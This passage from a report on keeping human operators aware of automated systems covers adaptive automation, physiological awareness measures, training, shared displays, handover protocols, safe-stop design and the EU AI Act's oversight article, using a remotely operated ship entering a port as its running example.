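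Asking people to think first also takes time, and an operator who has to do it 200 times a day will probably stop thinking. Mitchell and colleagues propose specifying which actions a software agent may take alone, so that people can concentrate on those that need judgement. They also suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, so that the reviewer can judge each step in context. Both ideas depend on someone correctly predicting which actions are harmless. On our ship, a small course correction is routine in open water but may be dangerous beside a tug.

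### Giving work back to a drifting operator

Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does according to the operator's state or the situation. The air traffic experiment by Di Flumeri and colleagues is a good test because its participants were professionals. Every five minutes, software used brain recordings to estimate whether a controller had been mostly vigilant. If he hadn't, it returned some tasks to him, enlarged his sector of airspace, asked him questions about the traffic and highlighted aircraft he hadn't looked at for a while. The software took over those tasks again once he recovered.

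Over 45 minutes, the controllers' vigilance scores fell by 49.9% with constant high automation and by 21.4% with adaptive automation. The software classified their vigilance as low for 60% of the time with constant automation and 39% with adaptive. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with adaptive automation, though the highlighting could have contributed. They rated their workload slightly higher (43 against 38 out of 100), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

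The experiment can't show that the brain recordings were necessary. Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a version that returned work at random times, which might have kept controllers nearly as alert without electrodes. They also had no objective measure of how well the controllers managed the traffic and didn't report how much the controllers knew about it. Four of the ten researchers worked for BrainSigns, a company in this field.

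Results from other kinds of adaptive automation are encouraging but may not carry over. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), a meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. Reducing workload helps an overloaded operator, but a bored one may need more work.

The main objection is that the machine gives work to a person just when she is least ready for it. If our remote operator has lost track of a ship near rocks, returning the steering to her could cause an accident. Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, suggest that the machine return work gradually as the operator's awareness slips, but take work over if her awareness falls critically low. That would require a measure that distinguishes a slight loss from a severe one. It would also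 give the operator another mode to keep track of, which would change with her own level of awareness.

### Estimating awareness from the body

Smith and colleagues tried to build such a measure. Their 31 participants wore six kinds of sensor, two for brain activity and one each for eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. For 24 minutes they managed a simulated aircraft's fuel, radios and warning lights, and took over when its autopilot failed. The researchers froze the simulation twelve times and asked 18 questions each time, six for each level of awareness. They then looked for combinations of signals that predicted the participants' scores.

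They judged the predictions by a number called Q², which is 0 if a model does no better than guessing the average score and 1 if it is always right. When they combined separate predictions from all six sensors, Q² was 0.21 for perception, 0.29 for comprehension, 0.34 for projection and 0.41 for the total. Using only brain electrodes and an eye tracker gave 0.48 for the total. Even 0.41 is modest, because it means a typical error only about 23% smaller than from guessing the average:

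1 − √(1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.23.

The true figure for a working system may be lower. To reduce noise, Smith and colleagues averaged each score with its neighbours before setting some scores aside to test the model. A test score could therefore share answers with training scores, and the model was also trained on other data from every participant. As a check, they shuffled the scores, and the method no longer worked. But shuffling also breaks the link between neighbouring scores, so this check couldn't reveal the overlap between test and training scores. They concede that the signals may not yet be useful for intervening in real operations.

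*Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that eye movements are the signal most reliably associated with direct measures of awareness. Evidence for brain recordings is promising but limited. Heart rate and sweating give mixed results, partly because they also respond to workload and stress. Some studies had fewer than 20 participants.

Mitchell and colleagues propose a signal that is easier to collect from people who oversee software agents. If a developer spends less and less time on each review but keeps approving requests at the same rate, she may have stopped checking them. Her employer could record her review times without attaching anything to her, but could also use them to judge her productivity. If she knew they were being recorded, she might leave each request on the screen for a minute and then approve it unread.

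### Practising the job and its failures

Operators who practise the work that the machine normally does need to practise the thinking as well as the physical control. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually does, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. A remote operator who only practises steering may therefore neglect the skills that fade most.

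Practice with failures is meant to teach people that the machine can be wrong. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to manage a simulated plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned about them, though not completely.

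The effect may fade if the machine then works perfectly for a year. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output from time to time, and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. They also recommend regular work without AI and rotating people between tasks. Nobody has yet tested these proposals as a package for agents. They take up working hours, and a planted error is dangerous if nobody removes it.

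Training in projection is less developed. *Situation awareness training as a prerequisite for handling complexity in Human-autonomy teaming* proposes to study whether practice in predicting changes makes people better at deciding when to control a machine more closely, but it has no results yet.

### Showing one team what the other understands

The remedies so far might make each operator in our port more aware of her own machines. For awareness of the other team's machines, the National Academies recommend displays that show both information and what it means for another role. In their example, weather affects an air force officer's flight patterns and an army officer's supply vehicles. In the port, a wind speed display would give both operators the same level 1 fact. A better display would also show the remote operator what the harbour operator comprehends and projects from that fact, which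 is that the wind will be too strong for the tugs in 40 minutes.

Showing each operator the other team's view clutters the display. The National Academies suggest filters that let each operator open that view when she needs it and hide it when she doesn't. But an operator who doesn't know that the tugs have a problem has no reason to open it. The display could open the other team's view automatically when a forecast affects both teams, although designers would have to anticipate which forecasts those are.

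The committee bases this advice on its own judgement and on earlier work with army command systems. It gives no trial results, and it lists as a research gap displays for teams spread across several military services. The committee also warns that an adversary could tamper with the data, in which case a shared display might mislead every team at once.

### Handing over in a fixed form

Hospitals have better evidence about handovers, although their teams are human. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied I-PASS, a fixed structure that junior doctors use when they pass patients to the next shift. Its five parts translate fairly easily to our port:

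| Part of I-PASS | What the doctors cover | What the port's operators might cover |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | How close the ship is to its operating limits |
| Patient summary | History, condition and treatment | The ship's mode, route and any faults |
| Action list | What the next doctor must do, and when | Turn off avoidance of tugs before they come alongside |
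| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If fog reaches the line first, stop the ship there |
| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor summarises it and asks questions | The harbour operator repeats the plan |

The fourth part requires the outgoing doctor to say what she expects to happen, and the fifth reveals any misunderstanding while she is still there to correct it. Starmer and colleagues compared 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals before and after the change. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

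This study didn't randomly assign hospitals to use I-PASS or carry on as before, so other improvements could explain some of the change. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the hospitals hadn't simply admitted healthier patients or counted harm less carefully. The programme also included training and feedback from senior doctors, so the study can't show how much the five-part structure achieved alone. It measured errors and harm but didn't test what the receiving doctors knew.

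The ship's computer may also change its plan a minute after one operator hands over to another, so the harbour operator would still need a display that shows such changes. She would at least know the original plan from the handover.

### Rules, liaison officers and direct links

A fixed rule about whose instruction prevails lets people act safely without knowing everything. The rule adopted after the Überlingen collision, for example, requires pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. Our port might decide that once a ship crosses the line, only the harbour operator may change its speed. The remote operator then wouldn't need to work out whether her colleague has noticed the fog to know who should act.

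Rules are easy to introduce, but they work only if people follow them. If each of two crews follows a rule 95% of the time, independently, both follow it only about 90% of the time. A rule can also be wrong for an unforeseen case. The usual remedy is to allow exceptions for danger, as the TCAS rule does, but recognising an exception takes some of the awareness the rule was meant to replace.

A liaison officer can deal with unexpected events that rules don't cover. The port might ask someone from the shipping company to work in the harbour control room, where she could explain why a ship had slowed down and what its computer was likely to do next. The drawbacks are her salary and the risk that information will be lost when it passes through her. Davison and colleagues' study of multiteam systems suggests placing liaison officers where they serve the team whose work is most critical.

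The machines could also exchange information directly. If the ship's computer sent its planned track to the tugs, they could adjust in less than a second, and neither operator would have to remember to pass the message along. But the operators would miss a conversation that might have taught each of them something. Aviation has had the same problem with text messages. Pilots on a shared radio frequency overhear a controller's instructions to other aircraft, but they don't see texts sent to those aircraft.

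Direct links may therefore make ordinary arrivals safer while leaving both operators less prepared for unusual ones. The port could show each operator a short summary, such as "tugs will now wait for the ferry", whenever the machines agree on a new plan. The operators would then have to do some of the reading that the link had saved them. The summaries are still worth showing where an operator may have to intervene, unless she couldn't do so in time.

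### Designing for an operator who isn't aware

All these remedies try to keep people aware or to supply a few of the facts they need. The alternative is to assume that the operator is looking elsewhere and design the machine so that nobody gets hurt. The machine can stop safely by itself, move more slowly or work within narrower limits.

Take a car travelling at 28 metres per second (about 63 mph) that needs one second to detect an obstacle and can then brake at 5 metres per second squared. It stops in

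28 × 1 + 28² / (2 × 5) ≈ 106 metres.

An automated car travelling at 28 metres per second (about 63 mph) needs about 106 metres to stop after detecting an obstacle. If it has to give a driver seven seconds to take over before anyone brakes, it travels another 196 metres and needs about 302 in all. A car whose sensors reach 120 metres can therefore stop safely by itself at this speed, but it can't wait seven seconds for its driver to take over. If fog cuts the range to 60 metres, the car can still stop itself in time provided it slows to 20 metres per second (about 45 mph).

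Regulators already use this approach. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, the car alerts the driver to take over when the system can't continue. If the driver doesn't respond within about ten seconds, the car slows to a stop with its hazard lights flashing. The first version also limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a later one allows up to 130 km/h.

A machine can stop safely only if it can reach a safe state without help before harm occurs. A train can usually stop on its track, because signals keep other trains away. An airliner can't stop in the air. Our ship can wait outside the harbour in calm weather, but if it stops in the channel, it may drift or block other traffic. Even a machine that is safe when it stops may endanger others, as the stalled drone boat did. Many machines stopping at once can also jam traffic across a city.

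The machine also has to detect that it should stop. The ship that met thirty racing yachts raised no alarm because its computer had detected no problem. Lower speed and narrower limits help because they don't depend on the machine detecting its own mistake. Halving the speed gives everyone twice as long to react and, with constant braking, cuts the stopping distance by three-quarters.

Narrower operating limits reduce the time the ship can work. If visibility at our port is below one mile for 5% of the year and below two miles for 12%, raising the ship's minimum visibility from one mile to two takes away another 7% of its sailing time. That may be cheaper than employing more operators, and compliance with the limit is certainly easier to check than operators' attention. But the stricter limit protects only against dangers that somebody has linked to visibility, so an aware operator remains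 useful for the others.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
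- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Two competent people must separately confirm a match from some systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

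None of these duties is yet in force for high-risk systems. The EU had planned to apply most of them from August 2026, but an amending law took effect on 27 July. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

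Article 14 does not cover many of the machines in the accidents and experiments above. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves cars, aircraft and ships' equipment mainly to their own safety laws. The EU is supposed to take the Act's requirements into account when it revises those laws.

The first and third abilities on the list resemble perception and comprehension. The list doesn't include predicting what the system will do next, which an overseer may need to do to intervene in time. Mitchell and colleagues complain that rules of this kind barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision. The duty to remain aware of automation bias is an example. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues more careful, so a warning about bias may do little unless the system also gives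 its overseer enough time to check.
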